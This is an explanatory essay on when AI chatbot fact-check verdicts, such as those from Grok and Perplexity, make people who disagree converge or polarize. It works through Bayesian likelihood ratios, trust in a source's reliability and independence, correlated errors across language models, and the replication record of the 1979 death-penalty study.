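# Whether disagreement about source reliability makes AI evidence polarize people or inform them

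## What does it mean for shared evidence to polarize people?

Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree look at the same evidence and come away disagreeing more. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by showing people research findings and written arguments. AI systems now supply a good deal of the evidence that people share, and people differ in how much they trust those systems.

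Suppose Ruth and Karl both see a post on X claiming that a new budget cuts funding for rural hospitals. Under the post, someone has asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether this is true, and Grok has answered "true". Ruth thinks Grok is right about this sort of thing most of the time, while Karl thinks it is slanted on anything to do with the government. Whether the same reply brings their views closer together depends on how much each of them trusts a "true" from Grok.

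Exchanges like this are common. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to the bots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, with politics among the main subjects. *Fact-check?* (2026), summarizing that work, reports that the people who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democrat. This hints that trust in particular chatbots follows party lines, but asking a bot is a poor measure of trusting it, because some users tag the bot only to mock whoever wrote the post.

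### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a credence should change when evidence comes in, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

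$$\text{new odds} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})} \times \text{old odds}$$

The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose everybody knows that Grok labels 80% of true budget claims "true" and 20% of false ones "true". The likelihood ratio of a "true" verdict is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Someone who started with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, which is even odds, should move to odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. Someone who started at 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, should move to even odds, a credence of 0.5. If the verdict had been "false", the ratio would have been 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and both people should have lowered their credence.

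A ratio above 1 raises a person's credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The starting credence affects how far the credence moves but not the direction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) bases its analysis on this fact. If Ruth and Karl agree on the ratio, their credences cannot move in opposite directions, however much they disagreed about the budget beforehand.

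A source can have a high hit rate and still be uninformative. A chatbot that labels 80% of true claims "true" but also labels 80% of false claims "true" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its verdicts should not change anyone's beliefs.

In practice Karl has no such record and goes by his impression. If he thinks Grok is barely better than chance, labelling 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones "true", his ratio is about 1.2 and he should become slightly more confident in the claim. To become less confident, he needs a much stronger opinion, for example that on this subject Grok labels 60% of false claims "true" and only 40% of true ones. His ratio is then 2/3, so he sees Grok as an anti-reliable source, whose "true" is a reason to doubt the claim. Ordinary distrust, such as thinking Grok just makes things up, can lower his ratio only to 1, which leaves his confidence unchanged.

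### Five outcomes

The table gives one set of before-and-after credences for each outcome. The "after" credences follow from the "before" credences by Bayes' rule, using the ratios in the last column.

| Outcome | Ruth | Karl | Gap | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 1.5 for both |
| Convergence | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.31 | 4 for both |
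| Widening gap | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.35 | Ruth 4, Karl 1.2 |
| Polarization | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.20 → 0.55 | Ruth 4, Karl 2/3 |
| Backfire effect | (one person is enough) | 0.60 → 0.69 in a false claim | | Karl 1.5 for a "false" verdict |

Parallel updating means two people move in the same direction after seeing the same evidence, possibly by different amounts. The term describes only direction, so it overlaps with the next two rows. Convergence means they end closer together than they began. Jern and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for cases where the more confident person moves down and the less confident person moves up. A widening gap means they end further apart although both moved in the same direction. Polarization means they move in opposite directions and end further apart.

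People often confuse the widening gap with polarization, but the difference matters in practice. With a widening gap, Karl is still learning from Grok, only slowly, and more verdicts of the same kind would move him further towards Ruth's view. With polarization, each further verdict, read the same way, moves him further away from it.

A widening gap is also weak evidence that two people disagree about the source. If Ruth starts at 0.20 and Karl at 0.05, and both give the verdict a likelihood ratio of 4, they end at 0.50 and 0.17. The gap grows from 15 points to 33 even though they judged the verdict identically. The widening is an artefact of the probability scale, since their log odds rose by the same amount.

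The backfire effect is different because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A correction backfires if it leaves someone believing a false claim more strongly than they would have without it. In the table, Karl gives a false claim a probability of 0.60. Grok labels it "false", and because Karl takes Grok to be anti-reliable, he moves up to 0.69, when he would otherwise have stayed at 0.60. The rise alone would not prove that the correction backfired. If a week of news coverage would have raised everyone like Karl to 0.75 without the correction, then the correction reduced his belief in the claim. Experiments on backfire therefore need a control group that never gets the correction.

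None of the five outcomes shows who is nearer the truth. Two people can converge on a wrong verdict and both become less accurate, and in the polarization row, Karl is the one who becomes more accurate if the claim about the hospitals is false.

Polarization requires likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1, which can happen without anyone being confused. In an example from Jern and colleagues, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and the other believes Smith is playing black, so the same board makes the first more confident that Smith is the stronger player and the second less confident.

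Henderson and Gebharter give a medical version in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, in which two doctors agree completely about how a test behaves. Among patients with the disease, the test is positive for 90% of those with high blood sugar and 10% of those with low. Among patients without the disease, it is positive for 30% and 80%. One doctor is 80% confident that the patient has the disease and 80% confident that the patient's blood sugar is high, while the other puts both at 20%. Averaging over blood sugar, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.40 = 1.85 for the confident doctor and 0.26/0.70 = 0.37 for the doubtful one. After a positive result, the confident doctor's probability of disease rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the doubtful doctor's falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

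The doctors split because they disagree about the blood sugar, not because they initially disagree about the disease. They would still split if both started at 0.5 on the disease. Similarly, Henderson (2026) notes in *Polarization and Disagreement* that differing opinions about a source's reliability can drive apart two people who agree on everything else, including the claim itself.

### The death-penalty experiment of 1979

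Polarization is therefore possible in theory, but the belief that it is common in practice comes in large part from one experiment, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. These students then read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it does not. For each study, they first read a card with the result alone and rated how much their attitude had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read a description of the method along with criticisms of it, judged the study's quality, and rated their change again.

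In "Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization", supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found it deterred murder and one that did not. Supporters rated the first study as better conducted by 3.1 points, and opponents rated the second as better conducted by 1.8 points. After reading both, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. The paper concluded that social science research "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

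Mixed evidence can polarize people even when everyone counts each study in favour of what it found. Suppose supporters give the study that agrees with them a ratio of 4 and the one that disagrees a ratio of 1/2. The product is 2, so they become more supportive. If opponents give the same two studies ratios of 2 and 1/4, the product is 1/2, so they become less supportive. The students' reports were stranger than this. After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported shifting in the direction of each finding. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters reported being more in favour following *each* study, including the one that went against them, and opponents reported being more opposed following each.

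The weakness in Lord and colleagues' finding is that they asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring those attitudes before and after. Someone who has just read a study they dislike may say "I'm more convinced than ever" to mean that the study was bad. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies to check this. On capital punishment, they found polarization when people reported their own change, but not when attitudes were measured before and after. On affirmative action, they did not find it even in the self-reports. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, judged that people do move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. They also suspected that people moved because they had thought hard about the topic, and that the new evidence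 contributed little.

The second problem, which took longer to get attention, was that all 48 students read the same pair of studies, so there was no one to compare them with. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed this by randomly assigning 686 people (the corrected count in the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) to read one of six pairs of reports. The pairs ranged from two reports against deterrence to two in favour, and some included inconclusive reports. Reading two reports in favour instead of two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself also rose in both groups, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

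Guess and Coppock also analysed their own data using the 1979 method. Among the 118 people who had read one report on each side, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. This replicated the 1979 result, except that this time the groups reported moving apart as soon as they had read the result cards. Yet the randomized comparisons in the same experiment showed no polarization, which makes it hard to keep treating the 1979 finding as evidence that beliefs moved apart.

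Coppock (2021) hypothesizes in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people from opposed groups generally move in the direction of the information, by a small and roughly equal amount. The hypothesis is about averages, and Guess and Coppock concede that an average can move toward the information while some individuals move away from it. Averages also move apart in at least one setting. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against the political position each participant cared about most, and found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

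The 1979 finding that has held up is that people rate a study more highly when they like its conclusion. Participants in the 2018 experiment did so too, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats this "biased assimilation" as well established. Evidently people can give a study a lower rating and still learn something from it.

Lopsided grading can also occur without motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Jern and colleagues suggest that the students may have assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most researchers disagreed with them. A supporter of the death penalty who believes this will expect those researchers to produce studies against deterrence, so a study in favour will be more surprising and carry more weight. Opponents with the same suspicion will reason the opposite way. Benoît and Dubra (2019),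 in *Apparent Bias*, go further and argue that unbiased reasoners should often be expected to polarize in experiments of this type. On either account, polarization alone would not show that people reasoned badly.

### Three kinds of AI evidence

The students in the 1979 study could inspect the method behind a result as well as the result itself. People who get their evidence from an AI system can only sometimes inspect the method, and trust plays a different role when they can than when they can't.

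With a bare verdict, such as Grok's "true", the reader can rely only on their opinion of the source, so trust determines the entire likelihood ratio. With an argument that cites its sources, the reader can check some of the facts directly, so trust matters mainly for the parts they do not check and for whatever the AI may have left out. The chatbot conversations in *Just the Facts* (2026), which reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, are evidence of this kind. With a photograph, recording or video that may be AI-made, the viewer must judge whether the scene took place in front of a camera, so trust concerns where the item came from, and a suspicious viewer can reject a genuine video along with the fakes.

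People had ample reason to doubt the origin of content during the war that began with the US-Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater than in earlier conflicts.

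## When can the same AI verdicts push two people apart?

When Ruth and Karl see only Grok's one-word answer, their likelihood ratios depend entirely on what they think of Grok. But most people have only a rough sense of how much they trust a source, and turning that into a ratio requires a model. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, where they studied what happens when several sources agree. Henderson and Gebharter apply the same model to sources that conflict.

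### A source that is either right or random

In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. An unreliable source says "true" with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The reader cannot tell which kind of source they have, and their trust, *r*, is the probability they assign to it being reliable.

Suppose an AI labels a claim "true". If the claim is true, a reliable AI is certain to give that label and an unreliable one gives it with probability *a*, which makes *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* in total. If the claim is false, the label can only have come from an unreliable AI, and the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

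$$\frac{P(\text{``true''} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{``true''} \mid \text{claim false})} = \frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a} = 1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)a}$$

which is above 1 for anyone with any trust at all. The same reasoning for a "false" label gives

$$\frac{P(\text{``false''} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{``false''} \mid \text{claim false})} = \frac{(1-r)(1-a)}{r + (1-r)(1-a)}$$

which is always below 1. So a single verdict moves everyone in the same direction, and trust sets only the size of the step. Someone with no trust stays where they were. The reader's credence in the claim appears in neither formula, so strong prior views cannot reverse the direction either.

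The derivation assumes that, before the verdict arrives, the reader treats the truth of the claim and the reliability of the AI as separate questions. Henderson and Gebharter adopt this assumption to exclude people who judge a source by whether they like its conclusions. The result about direction holds even if the reader connects the two questions, as Karl might well do by thinking that if the government really is cutting hospital funding, then Grok is probably compromised too. However much *r* differs between true and false claims, the AI labels a true claim "true" at least as often as a random answerer would, and a false claim "true" at most as often. The ratio for a "true" label therefore can't fall below 1. The result does depend on an unreliable AI answering "true" equally often for true and false claims.

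### One verdict, two levels of trust

Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.3. An AI labels the claim "false", and both think an unreliable AI would say that half the time.

If Ann's trust is 0.2, she expects the AI to label true claims "false" 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5) and false claims "false" 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.4). A "false" verdict therefore multiplies her odds by 2/3, from 7:3 to 14:9, which is a credence of 0.61. If Ben's trust is 0.8, the two percentages are 10% and 90%, so the same verdict multiplies his odds by 1/9 and his credence drops to 0.05. The table compares this case with two other ways of distributing trust between them.

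| Trust in the AI | Likelihood ratios | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.2, Ben 0.8 | 2/3 and 1/9 | 0.70 → 0.61 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| 0.5 each | 1/3 for both | 0.70 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 0.31 |
| Ann 0.8, Ben 0.2 | 1/9 and 2/3 | 0.70 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.22 | 0.40 → 0.02 |

Ann and Ben disagree about the AI by the same amount in the first and third rows, but the gap between their views of the claim widens in the first and almost closes in the third. The result depends on which of them trusts the AI. When the person who already doubts the claim is also the one who trusts the AI, a "false" verdict mostly lowers that person's belief, which moves the two further apart.

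The same two people can therefore drift apart after one verdict and come together after another. If the trust levels stay as in the first row but the AI labels the claim "true", Ann's ratio is 1.5 and Ben's is 9, so she rises to 0.78 and he rises to 0.79. A difference in trust widens the gap when the more trusting person already leans towards the verdict, and narrows or reverses it when they lean the other way. These effects should partly cancel over many claims if the AI's verdicts favour each side about equally often, but they won't if its verdicts mostly favour the side that trusts it.

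In the middle row, where trust is equal, the gap narrows only on the probability scale. The verdict divides both people's odds by 3, so Ann's odds are still about 5.4 times Ben's and the gap in log odds is unchanged.

The gap between Ann and Ben does not show how accurate they are. In every row, including the one where the gap widens, both end nearer the truth if the claim is false and further from it if the claim is true.

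People who distrust a chatbot often think it is slanted rather than random, for example that it labels nearly everything critical of the government "false". The model can represent this with a low value of *a*. Suppose Ann's trust is still 0.2, but she thinks an unreliable AI would label 95% of such claims "false". The ratio for a "false" is then 0.76/0.96, or about 0.79, and her belief in the claim falls only to 0.65. A "true" would have a ratio of 6 and would raise her belief to 0.93. Suspecting a slant makes the expected verdict very weak evidence and the unexpected one strong evidence, but a "false" still lowers her belief and a "true" still raises it.

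### What it would take for a "false" to raise belief

Ann will become *more* confident after the AI labels the claim "false" only if she thinks the AI is anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to label a claim "false" when the claim is true. Suppose she thinks it labels 60% of true claims "false" and 40% of false ones. The verdict then multiplies her odds by 1.5, and her confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Ben, whose trust in the AI is 0.8, still falls to 0.05, so a single verdict has polarized them. If the claim is false, Ann's response is also a backfire effect, even though she followed Bayes' rule correctly.

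The basic model cannot produce this, because its worst source answers at random. It becomes possible if we add a third kind of source, one that always reports the opposite of the truth. If *s* is the probability that the AI is of this kind, the ratio for a "false" rises above 1 exactly when *s* is greater than *r*. Ann's figures would fit an AI that has a 20% chance of inverting the truth and otherwise answers at random. They would also fit one with a 50% chance of inverting it, a 30% chance of reporting it and a 20% chance of answering at random. So Ann must think the AI is more likely to invert the truth than to report it, but she needn't think it always inverts it.

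Calling an AI anti-reliable goes much further than most complaints about AI bias. A propaganda bot that denies everything embarrassing to its owner is only slanted, and its denials are close to worthless as evidence. An anti-reliable bot would deny true accusations more often than false ones, perhaps because its owner ignores harmless rumours and suppresses only real scandals. Someone who says "if Grok denies it, it must be true" is committed to believing that Grok behaves this way, whether or not they have thought about it.

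### Two chatbots that contradict each other

Polarization is much easier with two verdicts than with one. Suppose Ann and Ben check the claim with both Grok and Perplexity, and Grok labels it "true" while Perplexity labels it "false". If the verdicts are independent, Ann and Ben each multiply their odds by both ratios.

Henderson and Gebharter give a worked example of this case. Ann initially assigns a claim a probability of 0.75, and Ben assigns it 0.25. Ann's trust is 0.6 in Grok and 0.4 in Perplexity, while Ben's is 0.4 in Grok and 0.6 in Perplexity. The example assumes that an unreliable chatbot answers "true" 40% of the time.

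For Ann, Grok's "true" has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.16 = 4.75 and Perplexity's "false" has a ratio of 0.36/0.76 = 0.47. Their product is 2.25, which raises her odds from 3 to 6.75 and her credence from 0.75 to 0.87. For Ben, the ratios are 0.64/0.24 = 2.67 and 0.24/0.84 = 0.29. Their product is 0.76, which lowers his credence from 0.25 to 0.20. The two have polarized, although neither thinks either chatbot is worse than random. If they swap starting credences but not their trust in the chatbots, Ann rises from 0.25 to 0.43 and Ben falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so they converge.

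Which way someone moves depends on how they rank the two chatbots. The clearest case is when unreliable chatbots answer "true" half the time. Each reader then moves towards whichever chatbot they trust more, regardless of how much they trust AI overall. An enthusiast who gives Grok 0.9 and Perplexity 0.8 moves the same way as a near-cynic who gives them 0.2 and 0.1, and someone who trusts both equally doesn't move. With any other value of *a*, people who trust both equally do move, all in the same direction.

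People can therefore move apart even if they agreed about the claim beforehand. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 0.5, and she trusts Grok at 0.55 and Perplexity at 0.45 while he does the opposite. If the two chatbots give contradictory verdicts, Ann ends at 0.57 and Ben at 0.43. Henderson and Gebharter remark that small differences in trust can grow into real disagreement in this way, which is true up to a point. Five contradictory pairs of verdicts, with the same differences in trust, would leave Ann at 0.79 and Ben at 0.21. But that requires ten independent sources, and it is doubtful that ten chatbots would be independent of one another.

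Henderson and Gebharter represent each person's trust in the two sources as a point in a square, with trust in the first source along one side and trust in the second along the other. When *a* is 0.5, people in one half of the square move up after a "true" from the first source and a "false" from the second, and people in the other half move down. Two people polarize only if the one who starts higher is in the upward half and the one who starts lower is in the downward half. If every combination of trust levels is equally likely, the chance of this is ½ × ½, or one quarter.

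A quarter is also the maximum, because any other value of *a* makes the regions unequal, and the product of two shares that add up to 1 is greatest when they are equal. The figure is about 24.5% when *a* is 0.4, as in the example, and about 15% when *a* is 0.1. More verdicts don't raise the maximum. If four chatbots answer "true" and one answers "false", far fewer pairs of readers will split than if the answers are evenly balanced.

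The figure of one quarter assumes that trust is assigned at random, regardless of what people already believe, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Henderson and Gebharter say that the correlation between believing a claim and trusting the source that supports it can be accidental in their model. In politics it probably isn't, as the party leanings of the people who ask Grok and Perplexity weakly suggest. If everyone who believed a claim put more trust in the chatbot that affirmed it, and every doubter put more trust in the chatbot that denied it, every pair of believer and doubter would polarize, and if the pattern of trust were reversed, none would. Polarization also requires the two chatbots to contradict each other, and how often they do so is a separate empirical question.

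The model explains the 1979 death-penalty experiment less well, as Henderson and Gebharter acknowledge. The students received both studies in the same format and had no reason to trust one researcher more than the other before reading the findings. In the model, people who trust both sources equally cannot polarize. Henderson and Gebharter think the model fits ordinary life better, where people have opinions about their news sources before the news arrives.

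### Counting several verdicts as one

Multiplying the ratios was valid only because the two chatbots were independent. People can also disagree about whether sources are independent, even when they agree about how reliable each one is on its own.

Agreement among people who share a source is much weaker evidence than it appears. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024) illustrate this in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* with newspapers that each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong. If three people make the same claim after reading the same paper, there is a 0.2 chance that it misled all of them. If they read three different papers, the chance that all three were wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

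To see whether ordinary people make this adjustment, Young and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 351 British participants. Each participant read about four politicians accused of misconduct such as tax evasion or bullying staff. For each politician, three commentators thought the accusation was true and three thought the politician was innocent. The experimenters described one trio as having very similar information sources, ideologies and backgrounds, and the other as having very different ones. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 before hearing from anyone and again after each trio.

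Three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three thought the politician was innocent. The testimony stayed the same, and only the descriptions of the commentators' backgrounds changed. On average, a trio with different backgrounds moved participants 9.3 points towards its view, while a trio with similar backgrounds moved them 3.9 points. The descriptions therefore determined which way participants moved overall. They became 2.9 points more convinced of guilt when the trio that thought the politician innocent had similar backgrounds, and 8 points less convinced when the trio that thought the politician guilty did.

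The finding is good evidence that beliefs about independence can reverse the direction of an update, but weaker evidence that they do so in real disputes. Every participant saw both kinds of description, so the experiment compares the same people under different instructions. It does not show that two people with their own differing views of a group of sources would update in opposite directions. Participants also read a plain description of the similarities straight after the testimony, which newspaper readers and chatbot users seldom do. Young and colleagues acknowledge this and cite several earlier experiments in which people mostly ignored signs that sources were not independent.

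Political opponents might come to disagree about whether sources are independent because each side already doubts the other's claims. In simulations with a version of the Bovens-Hartmann model, a reasoner who hears three sources agree on an implausible claim concludes that the sources probably depend on one another, since three independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake. So if you already doubt a group's claims, its members will seem to you to be repeating each other, while people on your own side will seem to have reached their views independently.

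In Young and colleagues' model, fully dependent sources are either all reliable or all unreliable, but the unreliable ones still answer separately at random. This assumption matters when the sources are AI systems. Suppose the reader's trust in each of three sources is 0.5, unreliable sources answer "true" half the time, and all three answer "true". If the sources are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the reader's belief in the claim from 0.5 to 0.96. If they are fully dependent as in the model, their agreement is a sign that they are reliable, so the ratio is still 9. If they also share their wrong answers, the second and third verdicts add nothing, so the ratio is 3 and the reader's belief should rise only to 0.75.

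AI models share wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so there is little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

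Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth roughly

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

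independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the human majority was mistaken, since people disagree a lot about sentences like these. Forecasts don't have that problem, because events settle them. There, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

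Asking chatbots from different companies seems to protect only a little against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs of open-weight models judged the same true and false statements, using both their internal activations and their written answers. With one way of reading the activations, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

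Two people who agree about how reliable each source is can still move apart if they disagree about whether the sources are independent. Suppose four chatbots label a claim "false" and two newspapers, whose reporters worked separately, conclude that it is true. Ann and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true and give each source a trust of 0.5, so each "false" verdict has a ratio of 1/3 and each "true" verdict a ratio of 3. Ben treats the chatbots as independent, so he multiplies their combined ratio of 1/81 by the newspapers' 9, gets 1/9, and falls to 0.10. Ann thinks the chatbots are all repeating the same training data and counts them as one source, so she multiplies 1/3 by 9, gets 3, and rises to 0.75.

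If Kohli's correlation is a good guide, neither of them is quite right, because four chatbots would be worth about 1.8 votes. Using that number as an exponent is a rough shortcut, but it gives a product of about 1.2. A reader who counted this way would end at 0.54, close to where they began.

If the newspapers had not disagreed with the chatbots, Ann and Ben would both have become less confident in the claim, Ben by more than Ann. Doubts about independence, like ordinary doubts about reliability, change the direction of an update only when the evidence is mixed. Shared errors also make chatbots contradict each other less often, which removes one cause of polarization but moves everyone towards the same mistakes.

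### How far these results extend

The Bovens-Hartmann model is only one way for evidence to depend on something besides the claim. Jern and colleagues asked more generally when two people who understand a situation in the same way can still change their beliefs in opposite directions. They considered every connected arrangement of a hypothesis, some data and one background factor in which the data are the end result. Both people agree on how the three are related and on all the conditional probabilities. They may differ only in their starting beliefs about whichever of the three the others don't influence.

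The arrangements fall into two families. In the first, the things people may disagree about affect the data only through the hypothesis. However much their starting beliefs differ, people will agree on how strongly the data support or undermine the hypothesis, and their beliefs in it will always move in the same direction. In the second family, people may disagree about the background factor, and it can affect the data without going through the hypothesis, as blood sugar did in the example of the two doctors. Their beliefs can then move in opposite directions, which can bring them closer together or drive them further apart.

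A source's reliability is a background factor of this second sort, because it affects the verdict without affecting the claim. But this arrangement isn't enough to make people polarize, since a single verdict can't polarize them in the Bovens-Hartmann model. The probabilities matter too. If the unreliable source always inverts the truth instead of answering at random, the likelihood ratio for a "true" verdict becomes *r*/(1 − *r*). A "true" verdict will then polarize two people who agree on how honest and dishonest AIs behave, if the one who starts out more confident in the claim thinks the AI is probably honest and the other thinks it probably isn't.

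Jern and colleagues also checked that their examples weren't rare exceptions. They assigned the probabilities at random, 20,000 times in each simulation, and found that the two people diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the arrangement and how they drew the probabilities. Like Henderson and Gebharter's quarter, these figures are shares of possible cases, and we can infer little from them about how often real people diverge.

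Jern and colleagues then tested whether people reason this way, using 417 participants and an invented diagnosis. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class was more likely, saw two contradictory test results and answered again. In one condition, the result that contradicted the likelier class named a very rare disease. A good reasoner should dismiss that result as an error and become more confident. Among participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% did become more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class of disease. Without that prompt, the most common response in the same condition was to become *less* confident. People shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but many didn't follow it, and Jern and colleagues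 call this qualified support.

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) extends the point about shared likelihood ratios from yes-or-no claims to quantities with several possible values, such as the size of a budget cut. One person's beliefs are higher than another's if, for every threshold, the first person gives at least as much probability to the cut being larger than that, and more for some threshold. The paper proves that if two people use Bayes' rule, consider the same values possible, and agree on how probable the evidence would be for each value, then no piece of evidence can move the higher beliefs up and the lower beliefs down.

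The example of Grok and Perplexity doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover people who disagree about how probable the verdicts would be if the claim were true. Ann and Ben disagreed about this because they disagreed about the chatbots. The theorem is useful for diagnosing polarization, since two careful reasoners who polarize over a single question must disagree about what evidence to expect if the claim were true or false. It is worth finding out where they disagree.

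Baliga and colleagues also describe an exception for people who are *ambiguity averse*, meaning that they prefer a bet with known probabilities to one with unknown probabilities. If such people have to predict a quantity, they will plan to hedge by keeping their predictions away from the extremes. Their need to hedge changes once they see the evidence, so to carry out the original plan they must revise their beliefs in a way that departs from Bayes' rule. People with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs can then polarize after completely neutral evidence, but never after the strongest possible evidence in either direction. A chatbot's verdict of "mixed" might therefore split people whom a plain "true" or "false" would not, though this extrapolates from the mathematics and depends on people planning ahead in a rather elaborate way.

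In most of the cases so far, people who followed Bayes' rule polarized because they disagreed about a source. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that people can also polarize over evidence that they trust completely and interpret identically, provided it bears on more than one issue. Suppose one claim is that the budget cuts hospitals and another is that it cuts school meals. The table uses the probabilities from Danenberg's example, which is about economic and immigration policy.

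| | Both true | Only hospitals | Only school meals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Ben before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Ann after | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben after | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

Ann starts with a credence of 5/8 in each claim, and Ben starts with 3/8. A chatbot then reports that the claims are either both true or both false, without saying which. Ann and Ben fully accept this and cross out the two middle columns, where only one claim is true. Ann's credence in each claim rises to 3/4 and Ben's falls to 1/4, so they have polarized on both claims.

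This happens because each of them uses one claim as evidence about the other. Ann thought the school-meals claim was probably true, so learning that the hospital claim goes with it makes her more confident in the hospital claim. Ben reasons the same way from the opposite starting point. More evidence of the same kind will not undo the split, because it only confirms that the claims go together. Danenberg proves that with two yes-or-no issues, this is essentially the only sort of shared evidence that can push people permanently apart on both. Evidence that one claim is true only if the other is false cannot do this.

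Benoît and Dubra had earlier worked out which evidence can split people on one issue when they are also unsure about a second. Danenberg shows that neither issue has to be secondary to the other, and the mechanism fits political argument well. A chatbot that explains why people who are right about the economy also tend to be right about immigration could drive its readers apart on both subjects, even if they all trusted it and what it said was true.

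But Danenberg proves that no single piece of shared evidence can polarize people in the strongest sense, which covers combinations of issues as well as each issue separately. Ann and Ben move apart on whether the budget cuts hospitals and on whether it cuts school meals. Yet they each become more confident that it cuts both, Ann going from 3/8 to 3/4 and Ben from 1/8 to 1/4. They also each become less confident that it cuts at least one, Ann going from 7/8 to 3/4 and Ben from 5/8 to 1/4. Whether a survey would show them moving apart therefore depends on whether its questions cover the cuts separately or together.

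## Do more evidence and experience with a source restore agreement?

Ann and Ben have seen only a few verdicts so far, and some old theorems give some reason to hope that their disagreement will fade as evidence accumulates. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually find it, as long as the evidence is informative. Two people who watch the same stream of evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they started. Joseph Doob had already proved in the 1940s that if an endless stream of data would settle a question, a Bayesian can be certain in advance of converging on the answer. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who agree about which events have zero probability will come to make the same predictions about future data.

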